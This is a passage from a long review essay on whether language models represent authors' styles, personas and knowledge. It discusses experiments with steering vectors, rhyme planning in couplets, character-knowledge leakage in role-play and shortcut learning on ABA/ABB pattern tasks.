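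| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers clearly noticed five of the six emotions. The texts became harder to understand as the strength increased, and Diallo and colleagues found that a strength of about 0.15 gave a good balance. The vectors were not always specific to one emotion, since steering towards anger raised an automatic classifier's score for disgust more than its score for anger.

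"Style" in this experiment means emotional tone, which is very different from an author's style. This tone may also be largely a matter of vocabulary. Barenholtz found that averages of ordinary word vectors can identify the emotion in a story quite well, so a disgust vector might do little more than make words associated with disgust more likely.

### Splitting an author into aspects

An author's style combines many habits, and a single vector may blur them together. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, therefore made a separate vector for each of seven aspects of style: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features. For each aspect, they had a language model paraphrase a sample of the author's writing four times with that aspect reversed, for example by making figurative passages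 literal. They then subtracted the activations for these paraphrases from those for text in the author's style to get the vector for that aspect.

The method depends on changing one aspect at a time, which was difficult. GPT-4.1 rated how much each aspect had changed in 200 paraphrases per target. The intended aspect had changed most in 98.5 per cent of the paraphrases for vocabulary, 93.5 per cent for tone, 63.5 per cent for perspective, 50.5 per cent for figurative language and 25.5 per cent for structure. It is hard to reorganise a passage without also changing its sentences and tone, so the "structure" direction contains much besides structure.

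Tran and colleagues then compared the directions in Llama 3.2 3B, averaging over 15 authors. The directions all pointed roughly the same way, which suggests that they share a component. After the researchers removed this component, 60 per cent of the pairs of remaining directions, or residuals, pointed in partly opposite directions. For instance, the residuals for perspective and structure opposed those for syntax and vocabulary. The residuals were substantial, with an average length 63 per cent that of the original directions.

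Averaging such directions loses information. For example, suppose tone is (4, 3) and structure is (4, −1). They agree on the first number and conflict on the second. Their average is (4, 1), which keeps the shared part but little of what was distinctive about tone. Tran and colleagues instead used a weighted sum. A number gets more weight if it is large compared with the other aspects' numbers in the same place, and an aspect gets more weight if it broadly agrees with the rest. In this example, the weighted sum is about (9.0, 3.3). Only the proportions matter, because the experimenter sets the overall strength separately. The second number is now 36 per cent of the first, compared with 25 per cent in the average, so the conflict still weakens what was distinctive about tone, but by less.

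To see whether the residuals carry style, the researchers steered the model with different combinations and scored its Reddit posts with a style embedding:

| What they added to the activations | Style score |
|---|---|
| Residuals alone | −0.166 |
| Shared component minus the weighted residuals | 0.153 |
| Shared component alone | 0.267 |
| Shared component plus averaged residuals | 0.315 |
| Shared component plus weighted residuals | 0.339 |

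Adding the residuals improved the imitation and reversing them made it worse, so they carry information about the author. This is stronger evidence than the negative correlations, which partly follow from the arithmetic. If the shared component is close to the average of all the directions, the residuals must add up to nearly zero, so some of them have to oppose others.

The shared component may not reflect the author's style either. Every direction contrasts that style with paraphrases by the same language model, so anything that distinguishes human Reddit posts from that model's prose would appear in all seven directions. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest repeating the analysis with paraphrases from other models.

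It is also unclear how much dividing style into aspects helps. In a related test, the direction for figurative language alone scored 0.463, which was better than the plain average of four aspects (0.442) and nearly as good as their weighted combination (0.485). But half the figurative paraphrases had changed something else more than figurative language, so that direction may already have mixed several aspects.

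### High scores from copying

Tran and colleagues also compared steering with ordinary prompting. These are the results for Llama on Reddit posts. All scores run roughly from 0 to 1, and those in the first two columns come from different style embeddings.

| Method | Style, first measure | Style, second measure | Overlap with the author's sample | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request to imitate the sample | 0.849 | 0.833 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
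| Prompt that covers the aspects in words | 0.654 | 0.558 | 0.111 | 0.597 |
| Konen's style vector | 0.637 | 0.502 | 0.065 | 0.573 |
| Weighted aspect directions | 0.656 | 0.676 | 0.039 | 0.681 |

The simple request's large lead is misleading because the model largely copied the sample, as Gemini did in Gupta and Ishihara's test. Its output was on average 23 times as long as the text it was supposed to rewrite and kept little of that text's meaning. Among the methods that copied less, the aspect directions did best on both measures, though they beat the aspect prompt by only 0.002 on the first.

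Readers' judgments are easier to interpret. In 114 of the 185 comparisons where readers had a preference, they chose the aspect method, running on Qwen3 4B, over TinyStyler, a smaller model trained specifically for style transfer. The vectors are therefore useful, but the researchers took the categories of tone, perspective and structure from textbooks on rhetoric and composition, so the result doesn't show that the model itself divides an author's writing this way.

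### Axes that nobody chose in advance

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) derived the style categories from the model's activations. They gave the model one prompt 30 times, with enough randomness to get varied answers, and averaged its activations over each answer. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept the top two. To interpret each direction, they steered the model both ways along it and had another language model name the difference between the two resulting texts in one word, such as "formality".

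Separately, eight people looked at the 20 prompts and listed the style controls they wanted. With Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 per cent of the axes matched a control someone had requested. When Mallavarapu and Gu applied the same analysis to embeddings of the answers' text, only 38.4 per cent matched, and those axes mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. People judged that 75.6 per cent of the steered pairs fit their labels.

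The model's activations thus vary along directions that people recognise as style, although the method used no definition of style. The comparison with text embeddings is less decisive than it looks, because those embeddings came from a much smaller model designed to compare the meanings of sentences, which would tend to give style little weight. A better baseline might count function words and punctuation.

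The matching was also fairly generous. A label counted if the cosine similarity between its embedding and a request's was at least 0.65, so "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm", and precision fell steadily as the threshold rose. Some requests are probably popular for almost any prompt, so matching each prompt's axes against the requests for a different prompt would show how much of the 72.8 per cent comes from generic labels like "formality".

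The method failed on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, where only 35.3 per cent of the axes matched. Its main directions mostly tracked structure and formatting. The procedure keeps only the two largest sources of variation in the activations, so it can miss style that a model represents well if formatting changes the activations more. Mallavarapu and Gu did not examine the smaller components, which may have captured DeepSeek's style. They also did not control for length or formatting in the other models, so some of the matching axes could partly reflect these too.

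### Neurons that respond to Melville

A direction can distinguish two styles without helping the model write in either. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this for single neurons in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The paper compared the model's activations on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" with those on imitations by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 responded differently to the original and the imitations.

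When 83 per cent of neurons distinguish two sets of texts, the texts must differ in many ways, and few of those neurons can be specific to Melville's prose. Enkhbayar then switched off the neurons that distinguished the texts best and had GPT-2 continue three openings based on the story. If these neurons produced the style, the continuations should have been less like Melville. Switching off five neurons lowered the style score by 8.0 per cent, but switching off 50 raised it by 25.7 per cent.

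The ablation results therefore did not match the correlations. Enkhbayar suggests that some of the neurons may suppress literary prose instead of producing it. But the score combined only the share of short words, the length of sentences and the number of commas, so a rambling text with plenty of commas could score well. Amplifying neurons that were more active on Melville's prose also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas, so the score probably responds to almost any disturbance. The largest reported difference is also inconsistent, given as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another. The experiment is a good reason to test whether style neurons matter for writing, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-2 produces Melville's style.

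### Choosing the rhyme first

The most detailed causal evidence concerns form rather than authorship. The Anthropic researchers who studied the opposite of "small" in three languages also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and Claude ended the next line with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

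The researchers changed those features to test their effect. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to fit. When they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". Across a sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the rabbit poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because their method missed some plans.

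Attempts to find the same thing in open models have had mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found with probes that the coming rhyme is easier to read at the line break in larger models, across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They also replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it did almost nothing, but the same replacement at the last word of the first line worked well. These two models apparently refer back to that word as they write and don't use the rhyme information at the line break.

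*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar split between two smaller models. Steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in the Gemma model for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no further rhyme was due. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in still smaller models, interventions could change the rhyme only at the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models on 8,640 composed lines and found that interventions at the line break strongly affected the next token but had no effect on the rhyme.

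Size may explain part of this pattern. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts something as a plan only if it causes a later word and shapes the text leading up to that word. In Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a coming word such as "accountant" that made the model write "an" instead of "a". This ability grew with size. In couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-27B used the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did not.

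Two models can produce equally good rhymes even if one chooses the rhyming word in advance and the other looks back at the earlier text when it needs one. The same could easily be true of style.

### Two vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from behaviour which of them the model itself uses. Their argument applies to every experiment that infers a representation from successful steering.

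For a small enough change, the effect of a steering vector v on the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the later layers respond. If some other vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.

The vectors v and v + u are then impossible to tell apart from the output.

If the later layers add the first two numbers of the earlier Shakespeare vector, v = (3, 0, 2), and pass on the third unchanged, the effect of v is (3 + 0, 2) = (3, 2). The vector u = (−3, 3, 0) has no effect, because its first two numbers cancel. Adding u to v gives (0, 3, 2), whose effect is also (3, 2). Both v and v + u therefore make the text equally Shakespearean, even though v + u changes the second number instead of the first. A researcher who had found only v + u might conclude that the second number carries Shakespeare's style, although the two kinds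 of text do not differ in that number.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two small models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector usually had a negligible effect on classifiers' scores for the text. They also extracted each trait's steering vector in two ways. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with either produced texts that scored much the same.

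These experiments are weaker evidence than the argument. The comparison of methods tested the two vectors only against each other, so two vectors that both barely changed the sentiment would pass too. The outputs also differed in ways the classifiers did not detect. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector moved the model's output scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. J varies from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another. Wider testing can therefore rule out some of the alternatives.

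Even so, the logical point holds, so the human ratings of disgust and the imitations of Reddit users are limited evidence of how a model writes without steering.

### What would meet the objection?

One partial answer is how cleanly the original texts separate in the model's activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measures this by dividing the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. In the Shakespeare example, the squared length is 9 + 0 + 4 = 13 and the total variance is 3 + 2 = 5, so the ratio is 2.6. Across six models and 38 data sets about personas, truthfulness and safety, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked.

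They also built artificial activations around a known "true" direction. In this data, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the extracted vector matched that direction, so good separation is some reason to trust a vector. But the artificial data had a single true direction by design, and researchers are still trying to find out whether a style has one in a real model. The evidence is also only correlational.

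A stronger answer is to show that later steps in the network use the edited activations as the thing they supposedly represent. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and keep track of a value that each move could change. They then flipped the value in the activations without altering the visible text. The model applied the next move to the flipped value in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, which could not have happened if the edit merely pushed the model towards one particular answer.

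Ordinary steering did much worse on a related test. Shih and colleagues took function vectors that made Qwen form past tenses and Llama translate English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the change that good examples in the prompt typically produced at the steered layer. When they shortened the vectors to that typical length, the vectors had almost no effect. Copying in the model's own activations from a good prompt at that one layer also did almost nothing. The steering therefore worked without recreating the state that the model normally enters at that layer. Shih and colleagues tested only two tasks, and neither involved style.

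The rhyme experiment comes closest to passing such a test for writing. Claude not only ended the line with the injected word but also chose earlier words that led up to it, and these differed from poem to poem. The method also breaks activations down into a small number of active features, one of the structural constraints that Venkatesh and Kurapath think could help single out a model's own representation.

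Researchers could put an author's style to the same test. They would first check that a vector works at the size it has when a prompt asks for that author, and that removing it spoils the imitation in the absence of steering. Then they would need a case where the same habits have different effects in different places, as a missing crossbar does in Hofstadter's Letter Spirit. For example, a novelist might write dialogue in fragments and description in very long sentences. Adding a vector that represents these habits should shorten the dialogue and lengthen the description, whereas a vector that only favours short sentences would shorten both.

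## Does imitating a writer require a model of the writer?

People write the text that language models learn from, so a model of where that text came from would include something about what those people believed, knew and wanted. Premise 3 holds for style only if a language model imitates an author by drawing on representations of these things, not just of her manner.

### Andreas's encyclopedia

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text well rewards a network for working out what the writer is like. In his account, a writer has beliefs B and desires D, which lead to an intention I to communicate something, which leads to an utterance U:

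(B, D) → I → U.

A language model is trained only on text, but the writer's unstated beliefs, desires and intentions affect what comes next. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so a good continuation depends on inferring what else such a person would believe. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations causally influence the text the models generate.

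Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia in which each article lists ten propositions by one unnamed author. Some authors believe one set of propositions, A, others believe a different set, B, and a third group believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, and a linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time. When he set the network's starting activations to their average over A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89 per cent of the time.

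The figure of 98 per cent may be the highest possible. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition, an author who believes everything will draw the first five propositions from a single set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. These authors write a third of the articles, so in 1/48 of all articles, or about 2 per cent, the first five propositions don't show that the author believes both sets.

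But on the same assumptions, counting the propositions from each set would identify the author equally well, because an author in this world is just a list of the sentences he might write. The experiment shows that training on text can produce a causal representation of the text's source, but not whether that representation captures a person's beliefs or only which sentences tend to occur together.

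Andreas also discusses real models, including the one with the sentiment neuron. In another case, researchers asked questions whose most common answer online is wrong. Models answered about 38 per cent of the questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt and 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, they answered less than 20 per cent truthfully. None of the prompts contained the answers, so the models were adjusting to the kind of writer described. Andreas regards such results as showing only a small part of what a full model of a writer would contain.

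### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character, using a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far rather than settling on one in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is asked to think of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never chose one. Similarly, one request for a letter by Jane Austen might produce an Austen who enjoys trains, and a second attempt an Austen who finds them vulgar.

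Andreas agrees that a model starts without committing to a particular writer. But he claims that it represents the writer's state internally, whereas Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on this. Convincing role-play fits their account whether or not the model has such a representation, so it doesn't show whether premise 3 is true. Neither does the behaviour described by a later theory, the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. As *R²A* (2026) summarises it, training on text enables a model to simulate many personas, and later training and the conversation determine which one it expresses.

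A sceptic can reply that a style is just a set of habits. Burrows's Delta can identify a novel's author from the rates of words like "the" and "but", without any information about the author's opinions, and a language model could use the same regularities to imitate her. Andreas's argument is weak for style, because knowing what someone believes hardly helps to predict how often she writes "but". It is much stronger for content, as in the rutabaga example.

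Style and persona can also vary separately. In *LLMpedia* (2026), models wrote encyclopedia articles in politically different personas. The persona affected which people the articles mentioned, but function-word rates stayed almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.98. These similarities are weak evidence that the style stayed the same, because they compare raw rates, which "the" and "of" dominate.

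A model might therefore represent any of three things about an author, and each needs its own evidence:

| What the model represents | Example: Jane Austen | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| How she writes | dry irony, balanced clauses | a representation that holds across topics, beats word counts, and changes the manner but not the content |
| What kind of person she is | a clergyman's unmarried daughter with little money | a representation inferred from text that doesn't state these facts, which affects what she chooses to say |
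| What she believes or could know | London is most of a day's journey away | text that respects her ignorance even when the model has the facts, and still uses what she did know |

Most research on steering towards a style concerns the first row. The evidence for the other two rows comes largely from work on chatbots and fictional characters.

### What kind of person is writing?

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a model of the user inside Llama 2 Chat 13B. The user is a writer, though the chatbot answers the user rather than imitating them. They had language models invent thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class. To predict these attributes, they trained linear probes on the activations at the end of an added sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user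 is". The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on new invented conversations.

The added sentence nearly prompts the model for the answer, so these probes may detect an inference that the model wouldn't otherwise make. A second set avoided this by using the activations at the end of the user's last message, and still reached 91 to 96 per cent. Adding the second set's directions to the activations changed the model's answers. For each attribute, the researchers used 30 questions, steered the model towards opposite kinds of user, and had GPT-4 match each answer to the intended kind of user. It was right 93 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Steering affected more than tone. When the model was steered towards a user of low social class, its answer stated that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before.

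In the test with real people, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average after six turns of conversation. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have scored about 86 per cent, because all 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and apparently all were between 18 and 64, which the study treats as one age group. Better evidence that the probes read something the model uses comes from a man who complained that the model kept suggesting dresses. The dashboard showed that it had classed him as a woman.

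Because language models invented the users in the training conversations, the probes may have learned a stereotype of teenagers rather than anything about real ones. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests this separately by checking whether a model's representations of demographic groups match survey data. For groups defined by religion and political party, the best correlation was 0.26 in the residual stream and 0.60 in a single attention head. So a model can represent people more realistically than a standard probe suggests.

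Word choice is another possible explanation for the probes' success. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggests that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. *Represented but misread* (2026) checks this more directly by comparing probes of authorship with classifiers given only short sequences of letters or words, or 14 simple statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. Only a probe's accuracy beyond these baselines is evidence that the network has inferred something about the writer. Later work on users also needs this check. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), for example, probes reached 100 per cent accuracy on users' self-introductions, some of which stated the attribute outright.

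### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a written description of a trait, and developers can use the resulting vector to monitor or change a model's character. Researchers later made ten vectors, one for each end of each of the five standard dimensions of personality, and found that they could combine them by adding and subtracting.

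These vectors are some evidence that models represent kinds of person, but personality is hard to distinguish from tone in a short text. A vector for extraversion might only add exclamation marks. If the vector represents an extravert, it should also affect the character's decisions, such as whether to accept an invitation, even when the tone of the answer is held fixed.

Some newer work uses "persona vector" for a whole character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), the vector is the average activation in layer 5 when the prompt says "You are" followed by the persona. At such an early layer, it might contain little more than the words of the prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives some reason to think such vectors can capture more. When earlier training moved a persona's vector closer to that of the default assistant, behaviour the model later learned under that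 persona spread more widely to other contexts. But the earlier training could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that the vector controls the spread.

### What could the character know?

A model can imitate a character's personality convincingly and still give the character knowledge it shouldn't have. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 10,895 interview questions for *TimeChara*, covering 14 characters from novels, each at a fixed point in the story. A first-year Harry Potter, for instance, shouldn't know about the flying car that he takes to school the following year. GPT-4o answered only 46 per cent of questions about the future correctly, although a GPT-4 judge gave it 6.26 out of 7 for personality.

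GPT-4o could work out where in the books each event happened, which was most of the information it needed, but it didn't use this reliably when it spoke as the character. When Ahn and colleagues had it place each event first, and then warned it if the event lay in the character's future, it got 94.5 per cent right.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. GPT-5.5 denied knowing about things outside a character's world 86.9 per cent of the time when asked directly, but declined to answer factual questions about them only 45.2 per cent of the time. The direct questions are a weak test, however, because a model that always answered "No" would get full marks.

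Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, avoids this problem. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what they said. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. Zhang measures how often a character mentions the fact from its own scene, minus how often it mentions the fact from the twin, which cancels out lucky guesses. A control checks that characters pass on what they can understand.

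| Model | Foreign speech leaked | Inaudible speech leaked | Permitted speech used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 smaller open models, average | 82 points | 87 points | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 78 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The best models therefore keep track of what a character can and can't know, at least in short scenes where the prompt states the limits. For some models, this depends on how the prompt is arranged. In a separate test with inaudible speech, rearranging the prompt raised Gemini's leaks from 0 to 21 points, while GPT-6 Sol stayed at zero. The smaller models usually recognized the limits but still broke them. For example, one character says of a conversation, "I can't understand a word they're saying," then adds, "Something about the parking lot, though."

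Zhang suggests that these models continue the scene as a novelist would, and novelists often tell readers what the characters don't know. If so, the leaks are compatible with Andreas's argument. The novelist writes the character's lines and knows everything in the scene, so a model that infers the writer of the text may infer the novelist rather than the character.

### Saying it and believing it

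In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model playing a character internally represents the character's beliefs as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and used a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The key statements were false but widely believed in the character's time, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". After they fine-tuned the model to play each character, these statements moved only 0.05 of the way from false to true on the probe's scale. When challenged, the model defended them 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for statements that were true both then and now.

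Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play is shallow. But a biographer can represent Darwin's belief in the aether without sharing it, so a probe for truth does not test premise 3. A second, more relevant probe could separate falsehoods the character would have accepted from those he would have rejected, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). We would expect this if the model kept a separate record of the character's beliefs, although the probe may only be detecting which statements sound old-fashioned. The model also defended falsehoods only 0.5 per cent of the time when the character would have rejected them, so it did distinguish the two kinds.

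### Writing from another century

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write as someone from a given place and time between 1831 and 1930, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s. A judge model compared the content of the answers with genuine texts, on a scale where genuine answers average 90. Trained classifiers estimated the date of the prose and how closely it resembled real prose of the period.

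| Model | Content | Average error in date | Resemblance to real prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 27.5 years | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 2.9 years | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 years | 23.7 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote much more authentic prose than GPT-6 Astra, but its content fitted the writer's situation less well. So a model can be better at imitating a period's style than its ideas. Recent models also tend to caricature the period, overusing "thee" and "thou" and making women exaggeratedly pious.

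Language models do use information about the writer they are imitating. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions but the wrong descriptions of who was answering, its score for written answers fell from 68.0 to 54.3. This shows that GPT-5.4 can apply a description supplied in the prompt, but not that it can infer one from the writer's prose.

### Jane Austen takes the train

Suppose a user asks for a letter from Jane Austen to her sister Cassandra about a railway journey. Austen died in 1817, eight years before the first public steam railway carried passengers. The user is therefore asking what she would have made of train travel, and the train itself doesn't count as an error.

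A grading rubric in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) draws a useful line. Period vocabulary or a single old-fashioned object doesn't count as speaking from the past unless the viewpoint shapes the substance of the answer. Applied to the letter, that gives tests like these:

| Detail | Error that suggests a copied manner | Success that suggests more |
|---|---|---|
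| Speed | She treats thirty miles an hour as normal. | She realises that her brother Henry could come from London for dinner and go home the same night. |
| Company | She buys a ticket and travels alone without comment. | She remarks that she needn't wait for a brother to escort her. |
| Post | She puts a stamp on the letter (stamps date from 1840). | She keeps to one sheet because Cassandra will have to pay for it. |
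| Ignorance | She writes that railways do not exist yet. | She describes the engine by comparing it with a kettle or a mill. |

Models do make the last error. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that" in up to 20 per cent of some models' answers. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that models often answer questions about events after the death of the character they are playing, and that they don't reliably represent, from year to year, whether the character is dead.

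The first row takes the most reasoning. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Darcy calls fifty miles of good road "little more than half a day's journey". Austen's house at Chawton was about that far from London, and a train at thirty miles an hour would cover the distance in an hour and forty minutes. If Austen had noticed this, she might have joked that married daughters could no longer live at a safe distance from their mothers. To write that joke, a model would have to connect the train's speed with family visits, and it couldn't get that connection from a list of her favourite words.

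Errors are harder to interpret. A letter about a train attributed to Jane Austen was most likely written by a modern humorist, and a model that inferred this would write like one, using phrases such as "It is a truth universally acknowledged". The letter would show that the model was not writing as someone in Austen's world would, but the model could still have a representation of that world, or of a writer.

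A model could also produce one good letter from remembered facts about the period, so a better test would change one fact at a time, as Zhang's twin scenes do. Henry Austen's bank failed in March 1816. The user could mention this in the prompt and ask for letters dated November 1815, then repeat the request but write that the bank prospers. The two sets of letters shouldn't differ, because Jane Austen couldn't have known either outcome. If the user instead writes that Henry has just confided his fears to Jane, her letters should change, perhaps with a worried remark about the fare.

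Even a model that passed might represent only a typical gentlewoman of the time. To check whether it represents Austen in particular, the user could ask for the same letter from Maria Edgeworth, a novelist of the same period. Edgeworth was an inventor's daughter who lived until 1849, so she could have taken a train and might well have asked how the engine worked. If the model represents two writers and not just two styles, the letters should differ in what each woman notices and understands, even after an editor rewrites both in the same plain prose.

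## Can a model succeed without the abstraction its success suggests?

Premise 2, that success on unseen cases requires an internal abstraction, is false if taken literally. Any test has a finite number of questions, so a table of every question and its answer would get full marks without representing anything the questions have in common.

The usual argument against memorization is that no table of feasible size could cover cases that nobody has written down. For example, suppose a prompt shows either "cup tree cup" or "cup tree tree", followed by "hat moon", and the model has to continue the pattern. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10,000⁴ ways to choose the four words and two possible patterns, which makes about 2 × 10¹⁶ prompts. Two million training prompts would be one ten-billionth of that total. If a network trained on them gets nearly all new prompts right, it can't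 be looking up the answers.

The reply rules out lookup tables but not shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, in which players keep dropping disks until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If there are 1,000 rows and each column is equally likely to hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, the chance that no column is full is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent. A program that stores nothing about the board and picks columns at random will therefore almost always make a legal move, even on a board that has never occurred before.

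### Building a shortcut into the training data

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, controlled which shortcuts were available. They trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns that Yang and colleagues had used to find a three-stage symbolic mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt had one complete example and one unfinished one. The real tokens were arbitrary, but words make the task easier to follow:

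| Rule | Complete example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup tree cup | hat moon | hat |
| ABB | cup tree tree | hat moon | moon |

The standard network was a 12-layer transformer the size of GPT-2 Small. When it had plenty of varied data, three attention heads in an early layer matched the third item to an earlier one and marked it as A or B, much as heads in Llama do. The network then applied the rule differently from Llama. It stored "hat" and "moon" in separate parts of the residual stream, and a rotation that depended on the rule moved the correct word into the part that determines the output.

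To test whether a network relied on the marks A and B, Li and Webb swapped them:

1. Average the activations at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts, and call the result e_A. Do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens, and call that e_B.
2. Run a new ABA prompt. At the third item, replace the activation z with z − e_A + e_B, using each layer's own averages and changing all the layers at once.
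3. Check whether the network now gives the ABB answer.

With invented numbers, let e_A = (4, 1), e_B = (1, 3) and z = (4.5, 3). The swap subtracts e_A from z and adds e_B, which gives (1.5, 5). This changes only the role and keeps (0.5, 2), the part of z particular to "cup" in this prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network switches to exactly the answer the other rule would give. The visible text still follows ABA, so a switch from "hat" to "moon" means the network depends on a representation of the role that works across different tokens.

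Li and Webb then created a shortcut by restricting tokens to one role during training. In the extreme case, half the vocabulary appeared only in A places and the other half only in B places. If "cup" is always an A word and appears third, the rule must be ABA, so the network can answer correctly without comparing "cup" with anything else in the prompt.

Accuracy on new prompts of the familiar kind stayed near its maximum at every strength of this bias, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent with no bias to near zero when every token had a fixed role. The biased networks therefore passed an ordinary test on unseen prompts without having the abstraction that their success suggests.

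In a second test, Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that tokens seen only in A places now appeared in B places, while the rules stayed the same. Networks trained with 100 tokens and full bias failed. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias, even though the shortcut was also available to them. A likely reason is that learning the roles of 10,000 separate tokens is harder than learning to compare two items, which works for every token.

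Two details make the main figures harder to interpret. Li and Webb measured flips in the biased networks on reversed-role prompts, so a low flip rate and a low score on those prompts are not independent evidence. They also don't state the vocabulary size for the 98 per cent figure, which matters because an unbiased network with 100 tokens had a flip rate of only 5 per cent in another of their experiments.

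### Variety, time and size

That other experiment was one of three in which Li and Webb varied the data without tying tokens to roles:

| Training data | Solved new prompts? | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 examples | no | near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | yes | 100% |
| 50 different tokens | yes | 0% |
| 100 different tokens | yes | 5% |
| 500 or more different tokens | yes | close to 100% |
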